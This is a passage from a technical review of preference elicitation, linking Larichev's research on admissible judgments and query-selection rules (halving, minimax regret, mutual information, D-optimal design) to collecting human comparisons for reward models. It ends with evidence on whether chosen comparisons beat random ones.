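The Russian decision researcher Oleg Larichev thought designers paid too little attention to whether people could answer their questions. In *New Directions in Multicriteria Decision Making Research*, Larichev (1987) proposed breaking each method down into elementary mental operations and checking each operation against psychological experiments. He classed an operation as complex if people contradicted themselves a lot when performing it or coped by ignoring some criteria, and as admissible if they made few contradictions and still took several criteria into account. Where there were no experiments,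 he judged by analogy and marked the verdict as uncertain.

The table combines some of his verdicts with later ones from the same line of work, which Moshkovich, Mechitov and Olson report in *Verbal Decision Analysis*.

| What the person has to do | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Give each criterion a numerical weight | Complex |
| State an exact exchange rate between two criteria | Complex |
| Compare two options from their marks on several criteria | Complex |
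| Compare two options as whole impressions | Uncertain, probably admissible |
| Sort options into classes | Admissible, depending on the size of the problem |
| Rank the criteria by importance | Admissible |
| Say which of two changes matters more, on one or two criteria | Admissible |

By this standard, Geoffrion and colleagues asked for two complex operations, setting exchange rates and comparing whole plans. The yes-or-no trades do better as long as only two criteria change. With four criteria, moving to a neighboring corner usually changes all of them, so the decision maker has to compare two complete options. Ordinal regression starts from such comparisons. Greco and colleagues defend them as consistent with how decision makers reason intuitively, while Moshkovich and colleagues report that others consider them highly unstable.

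Larichev attributed this to the limits of short-term memory, which holds about seven items. Comparing two homes with five marks each involves ten, so people simplify. In one experiment he describes, people who sorted options into four classes instead of two simplified considerably and began to treat some criteria as pass-or-fail limits. A finer scale can therefore lead people to take less into account when they answer.

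Moshkovich and colleagues cite further evidence against asking for weights directly: in experiments, different techniques for eliciting weights produced different weights. In simulations, these differences often didn't change the final choice, and equal weights did about as well. But in real decisions between close options, where the decision maker needs help, slight differences in the weights reversed the ranking.

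It is less clear whether people should answer in numbers or words. Moshkovich and colleagues report that verbal and numerical judgments were about equally accurate, but that people reversed their preferences much less often when they used words. Experts who assessed job applicants also agreed more closely when they used a few verbal grades than when they used a scale from 1 to 10. But *A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Huizingh and Vrolijk, 1996), which studies a method that derives weights from pairwise comparisons, points to overwhelming evidence that people attach very different numbers to the same words. This matters mainly when the computer converts an answer such as "much better" into a number, rather than using only the order of the answers. *Tailoring value elicitation to decision makers' numeracy and fluency* (Fasolo and Bana e Costa,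 2014) found that the better format also depends on how comfortable a manager is with numbers.

Describing some criteria in numbers and others in words can also skew choices. In 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, Chang and colleagues (2024, *Does counting change what counts*) found that people making hiring, donation and policy decisions favored the option that was better on the criterion shown as a number. If a home buyer reads that a flat is "12 minutes" from the station and has a "pleasant" view, the walk may count for more than the buyer would want on reflection.

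Larichev's table deserves some caution because it comes from people with a rival approach to recommend. He founded the school that promotes verbal methods, and Moshkovich and colleagues worked with him for years. They also measured contradictions and shortcuts, and a person can be consistent but wrong. However, the conclusion about numerical weights doesn't depend on this school alone, and no evidence from the other designers contradicts it.

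### Pairs, ratings, rankings and separate scores

Developers of reward models mostly use four formats to collect human feedback. A rater can pick the better of two outputs, rate one output overall, rank several outputs, or score an output separately on criteria such as accuracy and clarity.

The formats differ in how much information an answer can carry. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, the information in a coin toss. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a ranking of four outputs up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The ranking also yields six pairs for training, although the rater reads only four texts. But these pairs are less independent than six separate comparisons, because a rater who misunderstands one of the four outputs can get three of the pairs wrong.

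When several people rate answers, differences in their leniency can distort the pooled ratings, a problem that hardly arises with a single decision maker. If a lenient rater gives a poor answer 4 out of 5 and a strict rater gives a good answer 3, pooling the ratings puts the poor answer ahead. A pairwise comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers, so leniency affects both equally. However, a comparison cannot show whether the two answers were both excellent or both useless. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same limitation, since it uses only differences between scores.

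In the *JudgmentBench* experiment with lawyers, comparisons did better than scores, though only modestly for single judgments. The lawyers compared documents as wholes but scored them against a list of criteria, so the advantage may come from comparing instead of scoring, or from judging the whole instead of its parts. Asking for one overall grade per document would help separate the two explanations, and it is also closer to the sorting into classes that Larichev found admissible.

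### Whether the older ranking holds for long texts

Larichev distinguished between options that a person knows only by their marks on a set of criteria and options of which the person has a whole impression, such as everyday goods. He thought people had an enormous capacity for judging whole impressions, and that such an impression often contains more than any list of criteria. His table, which rates comparing two options as complex and sorting options into classes as admissible, may therefore not apply unchanged to raters. If it did, developers would have chosen badly by relying mainly on comparisons for reward learning.

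A short chatbot answer is more like the everyday goods. A rater who reads two explanations of the moon landing written for a six-year-old gets an impression of each and can compare them without adding up marks. Larichev's reasoning supports pairwise comparison for such texts, although he marked the verdict as uncertain.

How well people can compare longer texts depends on whether they can form an impression of each text as a whole, and not only on length. Practicing lawyers could apparently do this with legal documents because they have read thousands. A rater with no legal training who compares the same two documents has to check the argument, the sources and the wording one after another, and remember the results for the first document while reading the second. Larichev expected people in a similar situation to drop criteria and follow a simple rule. Preferring the longer or better formatted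 text would be such a rule, and the data on raters' preferences show that features like headers and paragraphs do predict their choices.

Separate scores for each criterion seem to solve the memory problem, because the rater can consider one criterion at a time, but somebody then has to choose weights to combine them. Researchers in the older field trusted this operation least. It doesn't get easier when a developer does it instead of the rater, by writing one formula for thousands of answers. A mistake in the formula affects every answer in the same direction, so hiring more raters won't correct it.

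The questions that Larichev's school trusted most are the hardest to use with texts. A computer can easily describe two homes that differ only in size and location, but two essays that differ only in accuracy and clarity are much harder to produce, because making a sentence clearer often changes what it claims. A language model could write such pairs, but someone would have to check that the essays didn't differ in other ways.

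The older conclusion about direct weights therefore seems to hold for texts, but whether the one about comparisons holds depends on the reader. Comparisons are a reasonable choice for short answers and for experts in their own field. For long answers on subjects the rater doesn't know, the older findings suggest that raters will take shortcuts, and switching to a finer rating scale would probably encourage more of them.

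## Rules for choosing the next comparison

In active query selection, the computer chooses each query based on what earlier answers have left uncertain, instead of at random. A query is wasted if the computer could have predicted the answer, or if the person can only guess. Even a surprising and reliable answer may be of little use if it doesn't change the recommendation. Researchers have proposed several rules that guard against these problems to different degrees, and a query that scores well under one rule can be worthless under another.

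### Cutting the range of weights in half

Take a value function with two criteria, scored from 0 to 1:

v(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

The weight w could be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose the person prefers the option (0.8, 0.2) to the option (0.3, 0.6). Then

0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.3w + 0.6(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.9w > 0.4, so w must be above 4/9, or about 0.44. The next pair should split the remaining range at its midpoint, about 0.72. The options (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.72) do this, because a person with that weight would value both at 0.49. Anyone with a higher weight prefers (0.6, 0.2), and anyone with a lower weight prefers the other option. Either answer halves the range, and ten such questions would narrow w to within 0.001.

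An uneven split removes more of the range than an even split only if the person gives the less likely answer. If a pair divides the range into 90% and 10%, an expected 82% of it remains (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 50% for an even split.

Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, extended this idea to many criteria. Conjoint analysis is a market research technique in which people choose between product descriptions and researchers infer what each feature is worth to them. With several unknown weights, the possible values form a many-sided region, a polyhedron, and each answer slices off part of it. Many different slices would cut the region in half. If the answers so far have determined the weight on price to within 0.02 but the weight on size only to within 0.4, the best slice is the one that shortens the range for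 size. The method finds it like this:

1. The computer finds the center of the region and its longest axis.
2. It takes the two sets of weights at the opposite ends of that axis.
3. For each set, it designs the product that a customer with those weights would like best within a fixed budget.
4. It asks the person which of the two products they prefer.

The budget makes the two products about equally attractive to someone whose weights are at the center of the region. Few people have exactly those weights, so most should find one product clearly better.

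A serious weakness of this rule is that it treats every answer as correct. Suppose the true weight in the earlier example is 0.6. The person would value (0.4, 0.72) at 0.53 and (0.6, 0.2) at 0.44, but they misread the table and choose (0.6, 0.2). The computer then rules out all weights below 0.72. It splits the remaining range at 0.86, the person correctly picks the option that suits a lower weight, and the computer moves to the range between 0.72 and 0.86. Further correct answers bring the estimate closer to 0.72, but it can never reach 0.6. The answers never contradict one another, because every question concerns weights that the earlier answers still allow, so an analyst would have no sign of the mistake.

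Toubia and colleagues reduced the damage from wrong answers by separating the choice of questions from the final estimate. A statistical model that allows for errors can estimate the weights after all the answers are in, so a true weight that a wrong answer ruled out becomes possible again. But the later questions will still have covered the wrong part of the range. The researchers expected their method to do best when people answer accurately and differ a lot from one another.

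Toubia, Hauser and Garcia later accounted for response errors when choosing questions as well, in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2007). In the example, if the computer assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, the mistaken choice leaves a 10% probability that w is below 0.72. A correct answer to another question with the same dividing point raises that probability to 50%, and one more raises it to 90%.

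### Asking only what could change the recommendation

Halving narrows down the weight even when a more precise value would not affect the decision. Suppose only three homes are for sale, w is the weight on size, and an earlier answer has shown that w is above 4/9.

| Home | Size | Location | Value if w = 4/9 | Value if w = 1 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
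| Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The last column contains the most a buyer could lose by taking that home instead of the best of the three, if w had the least favorable value possible. This is the maximum regret of an option x:

MR(x) = max over w and x′ of [v(x′) − v(x)]

Here x′ is any other available option. Each home's value is linear in w, so the largest loss always occurs at one end of the range. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) recommend the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is P.

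Their rule compares the recommended option, P, with the rival responsible for its largest loss, in this case Q. P and Q tie at w = 0.6, and whichever one the buyer prefers is the best home for every weight that remains possible. Either answer therefore settles the purchase, even though the exact value of w is still unknown. A halving question at 0.72 would settle the purchase only if w were above 0.72. For a buyer with a weight of 0.62, halving would take four questions.

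In larger problems, a single answer rarely settles the choice. If the person prefers the recommended option, that rival is ruled out as a better one, but if they prefer the rival, the maximum regret may not fall immediately. Boutilier and colleagues expected this rule to work well, but they didn't test it on comparisons. Their simulations used questions about whether a feature's value was above a certain number. They argue that halving alone suits product choice poorly, because it uses questions to learn about combinations of features that no available product has.

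Critics consider minimax regret too cautious because an extreme weight that hardly anyone has can determine the recommendation. Boutilier and colleagues respond that realistic probabilities for people's value functions are hard to obtain. They also point to companies using automated procurement, which want a limit on how much money they could still be missing. A good average result doesn't give them that limit. With a limit, the computer can also stop once the largest possible loss is small enough to accept.

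Like halving, this rule assumes that people answer correctly. In the example, the assumption is fairly harmless. A buyer with a weight of 0.62 who chooses Q by mistake loses only 0.01, because the two homes are nearly equally good for that buyer. But a mistake between two very different options early in a long search could permanently exclude the best option.

### What an answer is worth on average

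If the computer has some idea of how likely each weight is, it can calculate how much an answer would improve the recommendation on average. The expected value of information is

EVOI = Σ P(answer) × (best expected value after that answer) − (best expected value now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose every weight between 4/9 and 1 is equally likely. On average w is then 0.72, P has an expected value of 0.73 and Q has 0.67, so the computer would recommend P. It could ask one of these questions first:

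- **P or Q?** There is a 28% chance that the buyer prefers Q. In that case the average weight is 0.52, and switching from P to Q gains 0.039. The question is worth 0.28 × 0.039, or about 0.011.
- **A pair that splits the range at 0.72.** There is a 50% chance that w is in the lower half, but switching to Q then gains only 0.008. The question is worth about 0.004.
- **A pair that splits the range at 0.9.** The computer would recommend P after either answer, so the question is worth nothing.

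The halving question reveals the most about w, but it is worth less than half as much to the buyer as directly comparing P and Q.

This calculation is simple for three homes, but with hundreds of options the computer would have to work out the best recommendation after every answer to every possible question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) avoided this work in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* by proving that the options in the best "which of these do you prefer?" question also make the best shortlist to recommend, meaning the shortlist whose top choice is expected to suit the person most.

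In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) summarize the argument that the best shortlist to recommend is also the best question to ask. The computer can turn any question (a list of options to choose from) into a shortlist by replacing each option with what it would recommend if the person chose that option. Someone who picks directly from this shortlist does at least as well as someone who answers the question and accepts the recommendation, because that recommendation is on the shortlist. Any shortlist is also at least as valuable when the computer uses it as a question, since it can always recommend whatever the person picked. The best shortlist is therefore at least as good a question as any other.

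An online shop can therefore show a customer the three laptops it most wants to suggest, and no other three would give it more useful information for its next recommendation. Repeating the replacement step until the list stops changing is also a quick way to search for good questions. With 506 options, calculating the best query exactly took two weeks and this shortcut took 0.05 seconds, although its result can depend on the starting list.

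The proof assumes that people always pick the option they like best. A later article, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), also covers people who make mistakes. The result still holds, with a small qualification, if every wrong option has the same small chance of being chosen. It holds approximately if mistakes are more common when the options are similar in value, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

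### Questions that people can answer

Mutual information measures how much an answer can be expected to reveal about the weights when people sometimes answer wrongly. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the answer is certain.

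Suppose a developer wants to know whether a rater cares mostly about accuracy or mostly about brevity, and considers both equally likely. One query pairs a long, accurate answer with a short, inaccurate one. A rater who cares about accuracy picks the long answer with probability 0.9, and one who cares about brevity picks it with probability 0.1. Another query pairs two answers that are almost the same, so the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. Before asking, the developer would expect a 50–50 result from both queries. The mutual information is the entropy of that prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if the developer already knew what the rater cared about:

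- **Very different answers:** H(0.5) − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits
- **Nearly identical answers:** H(0.5) − H(0.55) = 1 − 0.993 = 0.007 bits

The rater's choice between the very different answers changes the odds from even to nine to one, while a choice between the nearly identical ones changes them only to 55 to 45. A rule based only on how unpredictable the rater's choice is would rate both queries equally.

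*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) made this rule practical for comparisons. The information that an answer provides about the weights equals the information that the weights provide about the answer, so the computer can use the formula above, which involves only the entropies of yes-or-no answers. This avoids calculating how uncertain the weights would be after each possible answer to each possible question, which would require an enormous number of updates.

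*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong without it. In one example, a household robot has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The answer could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, so under a halving rule the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. Volume removal, a popular version of halving for noisy answers, is even worse in theory. Its score is highest when the person is equally likely to pick any of the options, whatever the person's weights are, so a query with identical options gets the highest possible score. According to the paper, programs using this rule have worked in practice only because their search settles on some other query before finding the highest-scoring one. Under mutual information, identical options score zero.

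Bıyık and colleagues call the resulting questions easy, but their formula accounts only for mistakes people make because two options have similar values. Comparing two long legal documents of very different quality would therefore count as easy, even for a layperson. The researchers do let the developer give each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer. The computer subtracts this cost from the information the question would provide, and stops once every question's cost outweighs its information. A developer could set a higher cost for long texts, but would first have to measure how much harder they are to judge.

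Choosing one question at a time could miss a better sequence, but the loss is limited. If the computer chooses from a finite list, asking three times as many questions as the best possible sequence provides at least 95% of that sequence's information.

A bigger obstacle for developers is that the computer is supposed to update its model after every answer. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that retraining a large neural network takes too long for that, so developers usually pick a whole batch of questions with the highest individual scores. Adding up these scores can count the same information several times. If a hundred pairs all test whether raters like bullet points, each may look informative, but most add little after the first few answers.

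### D-optimal design

D-optimal design is an older rule from statistics that scores a set of comparisons as a whole, so it avoids this double counting. It applies to reward models because, as Liu and colleagues explain, fitting a weighted sum of features to comparisons is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Let z be the list of differences between two answers' features, and p the probability that a rater prefers the first. A set of comparisons then yields the matrix

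M = Σ p(1 − p)·z·zᵀ

which measures how precisely the comparisons determine the weights. A D-optimal design is the set of pairs with the largest determinant of M. This makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible in volume.

Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and clarity. Raters have already judged ten pairs that differ only in accuracy and two that differ only in clarity. The differences are all the same size, and every pair was a close call. Ignoring a constant factor, M has 10 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 20. Another accuracy pair would raise the determinant to 11 × 2 = 22, and another clarity pair would raise it to 10 × 3 = 30, so the rule selects a clarity pair. Toubia and colleagues noticed that their method, which cuts across the longest axis, works in much the same way.

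The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when p is 0.9. A pair therefore contributes most when the two answers have very different features but seem about equally good overall, such as a thorough answer with one mistake and a brief answer without any. Two nearly identical answers are also a close call, but their z is almost zero, so they contribute almost nothing. A pair may be a tie under the computer's current estimate even though most of the weights that are still possible would clearly favor one answer or the other.

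Because p depends on the weights, which the developer is trying to estimate, designers often assume that every pair is a tie. This lets them fix all the questions in advance. Otherwise they have to collect answers in rounds and update the estimated weights between rounds.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) describes D-optimal design as particularly popular in recent work on choosing comparisons for language models, including work on direct preference optimization. It also discusses G-optimal design, which minimizes the greatest uncertainty about the reward difference within any pair on a given list. Zhao and Jun object that both rules measure only how uncertain a difference is, not whether the uncertainty could change which answer wins.

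For example, the difference in reward might be between 1 and 5 for one pair, and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. G-optimal design would concentrate on the first pair because its range is wider, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun divide the uncertainty about each pair by the size of the difference, which directs questions to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. This makes sense if the goal is to predict every winner. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the rewards, so a developer may still want to know whether the difference is 1 or 5.

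All these calculations treat the features as fixed. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually train the whole reward model, which changes the features along with the weights. A set of pairs optimal for the original features may no longer be optimal by the end of training.

### Comparing what an agent does

Some researchers use comparisons to find the weights a person places on objectives that an AI agent already measures. Bıyık and colleagues do this with a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of features of its movements. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) also uses mutual information to choose comparisons that reveal a decision maker's weights during a search for good options.

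Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, instead choose comparisons that lead to a set of equations. Their agent might be a navigation program that takes travel time, traffic and scenery into account. It can predict how any policy, or rule of behavior, will perform on each objective, but it doesn't know how much the user cares about each one. The method has four steps:

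1. For each objective, the computer finds the policy that does best on that objective alone. The user compares these policies, and the favorite becomes the benchmark.
2. The computer finds further policies whose results are not just combinations of the results it already has.
3. Using more comparisons, it estimates how many times as valuable as the benchmark each of these policies is.
4. The ratios form a set of linear equations. The computer solves them for the weights and then calculates the best policy for this user.

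The ratios are similar to the exchange rates that Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg asked for in 1972, but here the user never has to name a number. The number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. Users may also say that they cannot tell two policies apart, but the method assumes they otherwise make no mistakes.

Shao and colleagues have users compare policies because a single outcome can be misleading. Their example is a trip to the airport that takes 40 minutes by car nine times out of ten and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive takes 54 minutes on average, but no single trip would show this. A rater who sees one answer from each of two chatbots can be misled in the same way if one chatbot alternates between excellent and terrible answers and the other is always mediocre.

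### Finding one option or learning a function

Someone who only has to make one decision can leave most of their preferences unexamined. Bhattacharjya and Kephart (2014), in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, describe Zoe, a manager choosing among four job candidates. Zoe drops Diane, who is no better than Chris on any criterion, and then Bob, who beats Alice on only one criterion, by a single point. Alice and Chris have the same communication skills, so they can differ only on experience, technical skills and references. Zoe decides that one more point for technical skills would be worth one of Alice's six years of experience. After this hypothetical swap, Alice matches Chris on technical skills and is still ahead on experience and references, so Zoe hires her without having to decide how much references matter.

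A reward model can't leave such questions open. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example has chosen P over Q, which shows only that w is above 0.6. If a new home scores 1.0 for size and 0.1 for location, that choice doesn't settle whether the new home is better than P, because the answer depends on whether w is above or below two thirds. The buyer can answer another question, but usually nobody is available to do so during the training of a language model.

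| Rule | What a good query reduces | Main aim | Allows for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | The range of possible weights | Learning a function | Only in the later, probabilistic version |
| Minimax regret | The largest possible loss from the recommendation | Finding an option | No |
| Expected value of information | The average loss from the recommendation | Finding an option | Yes |
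| Mutual information | Uncertainty about the weights | Learning a function | Yes |
| D-optimal design | The volume of the region of plausible weights | Learning a function | Yes |

The main goal of reward learning is to learn a function, so mutual information and D-optimal design suit it better than the rules for finding the best option. Zhao and Jun make a similar point with an example in which a prompt has three possible answers, and a reward model correctly identifies the best but may still confuse the second-best with the third. This error matters because a language model that rarely writes the best answer can improve only if the reward distinguishes between the other two.

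Developers need a function that is most accurate for high-scoring answers, since errors there do the most damage in training. Neither mutual information about the weights nor D-optimal design takes this into account. Houlsby and colleagues defend the general approach by arguing that a developer may not know in advance how people will use a model or which mistakes will be harmful. That is partly true of a chatbot, since nobody knows what users will ask, but developers can see what answers it currently gives.

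Houlsby and colleagues also mention methods for choosing the questions that reveal most about points of interest specified in advance. In reward learning, these points could be the language model's current highest-scoring answers. Developers would have to replace them regularly, because the model's answers change during training.

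## Whether chosen comparisons beat random ones

Picking pairs at random requires no model and no calculation, so a selection rule is worthwhile only if it reaches the same accuracy with noticeably fewer answers. Most researchers who have compared the two had a computer program answer the questions. In those tests, pairs chosen by a rule often do better than random ones, but not always. Fewer tests have used people's answers, and their results conflict.

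### Programs that stand in for people

A simulated respondent is a program that answers queries using a value function the researcher has written. Given two homes, it picks the one with the higher value. The researcher can repeat this thousands of times with almost no effort. They also know which home is best according to the value function, so they can measure how far the final recommendation falls short of it.

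Researchers in reward learning call such a program a simulated teacher. They usually work with games or simulated robots that already have a true reward, and the program marks the clip of behavior with the higher reward as better. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tasks, made these teachers less perfect. Researchers can set the program to err more often when two clips earn similar rewards, reverse a fixed share of answers at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, call two similar clips equal, or skip a pair when neither clip shows the desired behavior.

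Someone had to think of each of these faults and write it as a formula. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that simulated answers can miss much of how real raters behave. Real raters get tired or distracted, misunderstand the task, disagree with one another and take anything from seconds to minutes to reply. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, training went wrong because a single rater departed from the usual schedule, which a program that answers instantly would not have revealed. Kaufmann and colleagues still want simulated answers in every evaluation, because they make comparisons between methods cheap and fair, but object to using them alone.

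Operations researchers also rely heavily on simulation. Afsar and colleagues reviewed 45 papers containing 48 experiments on interactive methods, most of them from the preceding 20 years.

| Who answered the questions | Experiments |
|---|---|
| A value function | 15 |
| An artificial decision maker | 3 |
| One person | 18 |
| Several people | 12 |

People took part in 30 of the 48 experiments, but in 16 of those the researchers made up the answers themselves to show how their method worked, so at least 34 experiments had no independent decision maker. The groups were mostly students and university staff, and experts on the problem took part in only four experiments.

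The choice of respondent also limits what researchers can test. They can use a value function to simulate choosing the better of two options, but it gives them no natural way to set a desired level for each criterion. None of the 18 experiments that required the decision maker to name such levels used a value function. In 27 experiments, the search ended when the decision maker was satisfied, a judgment that no program simulated. Afsar and colleagues listed 15 properties that a good interactive method should have, but the experiments had measured only seven, which did not include the ability to handle uncertain answers.

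Artificial decision makers are meant to simulate more of this behavior. One type combines fixed core preferences with a part that changes with the current situation, and uses both to produce new desired levels. Because extensive tests with people can be too expensive, Chen, Miettinen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods*, built an artificial decision maker that first explores the options to find a promising region and then refines solutions within it. Such a program changes its requests during the search, as people do, but only in ways the researcher has specified.

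### Selection with simulated answers

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained small neural networks to predict which of two clips of simulated behavior was better. Their 12 tasks included walking, twirling a pen in a robot hand and navigating a maze. In each task, the program started with eight answers and then asked 60 more questions, choosing pairs from a pool of 150,000 either at random or by mutual information. The simulated teacher followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which made it answer wrongly roughly 5–15% of the time, mostly when the two clips were nearly equally good.

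Calculating mutual information requires a collection of reward models that all fit the answers so far. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of producing this collection. They measured how well the models predicted 3,000 other comparisons as the answers accumulated, and summarized each run in a single score, where higher is better.

| Source of the plausible reward models | Gain in score from selection | p-value |
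|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation, a bell curve around the best-fitting network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate after each answer | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if selection made no difference. Selection clearly helped three of the five methods. It didn't help dropout, and the small gain for the Kalman filter, the researchers' own method, could be due to chance.

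How the program learned from the answers often mattered more than which pairs it asked about. With selected pairs, the Kalman filter scored 0.05 higher than the five separate networks. Selection added only 0.01 to its score, so with random pairs it still scored about 0.04 higher than the five networks did with selected ones. A developer might therefore gain more by improving the model than by choosing better pairs.

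Whether chosen pairs beat random ones also depends on the selection rule. When Zhou and Biyik chose the pairs on which the plausible models disagreed most, selection no longer beat random choice for either of the two best methods. Like halving, this rule considers only which clip each model ranks higher, so it may choose pairs that are nearly tied under every model. Choosing the pairs with the least predictable answers didn't help these two methods either.

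In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, as a rough substitute for calculating the value of information. In tests with simulated answers, the system did better in some tasks when they used random pairs instead.

Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better behavior. Zhou and Biyik trained agents using the reward models from all five methods. The agents performed about equally well, and close to agents trained on the true reward, although the scores of the best and worst reward models had differed by 0.25 with selected pairs. This may be partly because the agents learned from a fixed collection of recorded behavior, which gave them little opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors. The differences might matter more if agents searched harder for high scores.

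*Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems* (Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen, 2017) simulated decision makers looking for the best option on a list. A program chose the comparison that would most reduce either the number of options that could still be the best or the uncertainty about which one was. This improved most on random questions when there were many options, few criteria, and value functions with few straight pieces. Few criteria and pieces leave few unknowns, so one well-chosen answer can settle many other comparisons, and a random question often compares a pair whose winner the program could already work out.

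Reward learning has an enormous number of options, but a reward model can have thousands of features, so by this standard choosing comparisons is less promising there. It may be more promising than it looks if raters' choices depend mostly on a handful of features, as Movva and colleagues found, but the program would have to identify those features.

### Selection with people's answers

Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen also tested selection rules on people. In *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models* (2017), 101 people compared pairs drawn from ten mobile phone packages, which differed on four criteria, so that the program could rank all ten. If the program doesn't use a value function to infer some of the answers, ranking them can take 22 comparisons or more.

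Ciomek's doctoral thesis, *Nowe metody dezagregacji preferencji i analizy post factum z wykorzystaniem modelu wiedzy* (2019), describes one of the most effective rules for choosing comparisons for such rankings. For each possible question, the program counts how many pairs would remain unsettled after each answer, then picks the question with the lowest average. Suppose 20 pairs are unsettled now. Comparing packages A and B would leave 6 or 18, depending on the answer, while comparing C and D would leave 14 either way. If both answers are equally likely, the first comparison leaves 12 on average, so the rule selects A and B. Ciomek notes that for a single decision maker, limiting the worst case may be more worthwhile, which favors C and D. The average matters more when many people answer, as they do in reward learning.

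The rules that worked well in the simulations also worked well in the experiment with people. However, these rules are designed to settle a ranking quickly, and the resulting ranking can still be wrong. A mistaken answer does more damage when it settles the order of more pairs.

In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003), Toubia, Hauser and two colleagues tested predictions against consumers' real choices. They questioned 330 people about laptop bags, then let them choose a real one worth about $100. Some people answered questions chosen by an early version of the halving method, while others answered a fixed set of questions or used an older adaptive program. The results supported the halving method, even though a carefully designed fixed set is harder to beat than random questions. But people stated how strongly they preferred one bag to the other, so each answer carried more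 information than a rater's simple choice.

The user study in *Asking Easy Questions* compared two rules for choosing questions about a robot's movements, mutual information and volume removal. People found the questions chosen by mutual information easier to answer, and the robot learned their preferences faster from them. This is good evidence for preferring mutual information to volume removal, but little evidence about whether either rule beats choosing pairs at random.

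Chosen comparisons beat random ones in a test on language model data. Zhao and Jun hid the answers to a set of comparisons that people had made for Anthropic, then revealed only the answers to the pairs each selection rule chose, 50 at a time. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. Over 50 runs, it predicted people's other choices more accurately with their own rule than with random selection or any of four established rules. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, because this version made no use of the answers collected. Always asking about the pairs that seemed closest was slow at first but eventually did about as well as the new rule.

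Zhao and Jun then had the trained reward models choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and used two larger reward models to evaluate the choices. Their rule did better than all five alternatives on average, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Replaying old answers in this way keeps the mistakes and disagreements of real raters in the test. But the raters never had to answer the selected pairs one after another, so a replay can't show whether a long run of close comparisons makes people careless.

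Zhou and Biyik got the opposite result in a similar test, when they repeated their experiment on all 12 robot tasks with answers that crowd workers had given for an earlier project. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with selected pairs than with random ones. One of them had led the work on *Asking Easy Questions* and presumably hoped that selection would help, which makes the negative result more credible.

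The two results may differ because of the number of answers. Zhou and Biyik's programs used 60 questions, hardly more than a single batch in Zhao and Jun's test. With so few answers, many of them unreliable, a small advantage could easily be missed.

Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd workers had different preferences, while their method assumes a single annotator. Suppose 60% of raters like a robot to walk fast and 40% like it to walk smoothly. When they compare a fast, jerky walk with a slow, smooth one, their answers will stay split 60 to 40 no matter how many the program collects. A program that assumes one consistent rater may spend many questions on such pairs without learning much. Zhou and Biyik did not test this explanation, for example by collecting all the answers from one rater. Zhao and Jun's data also came from many people, so selection can help even with many raters.

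### Informative pairs and difficult pairs

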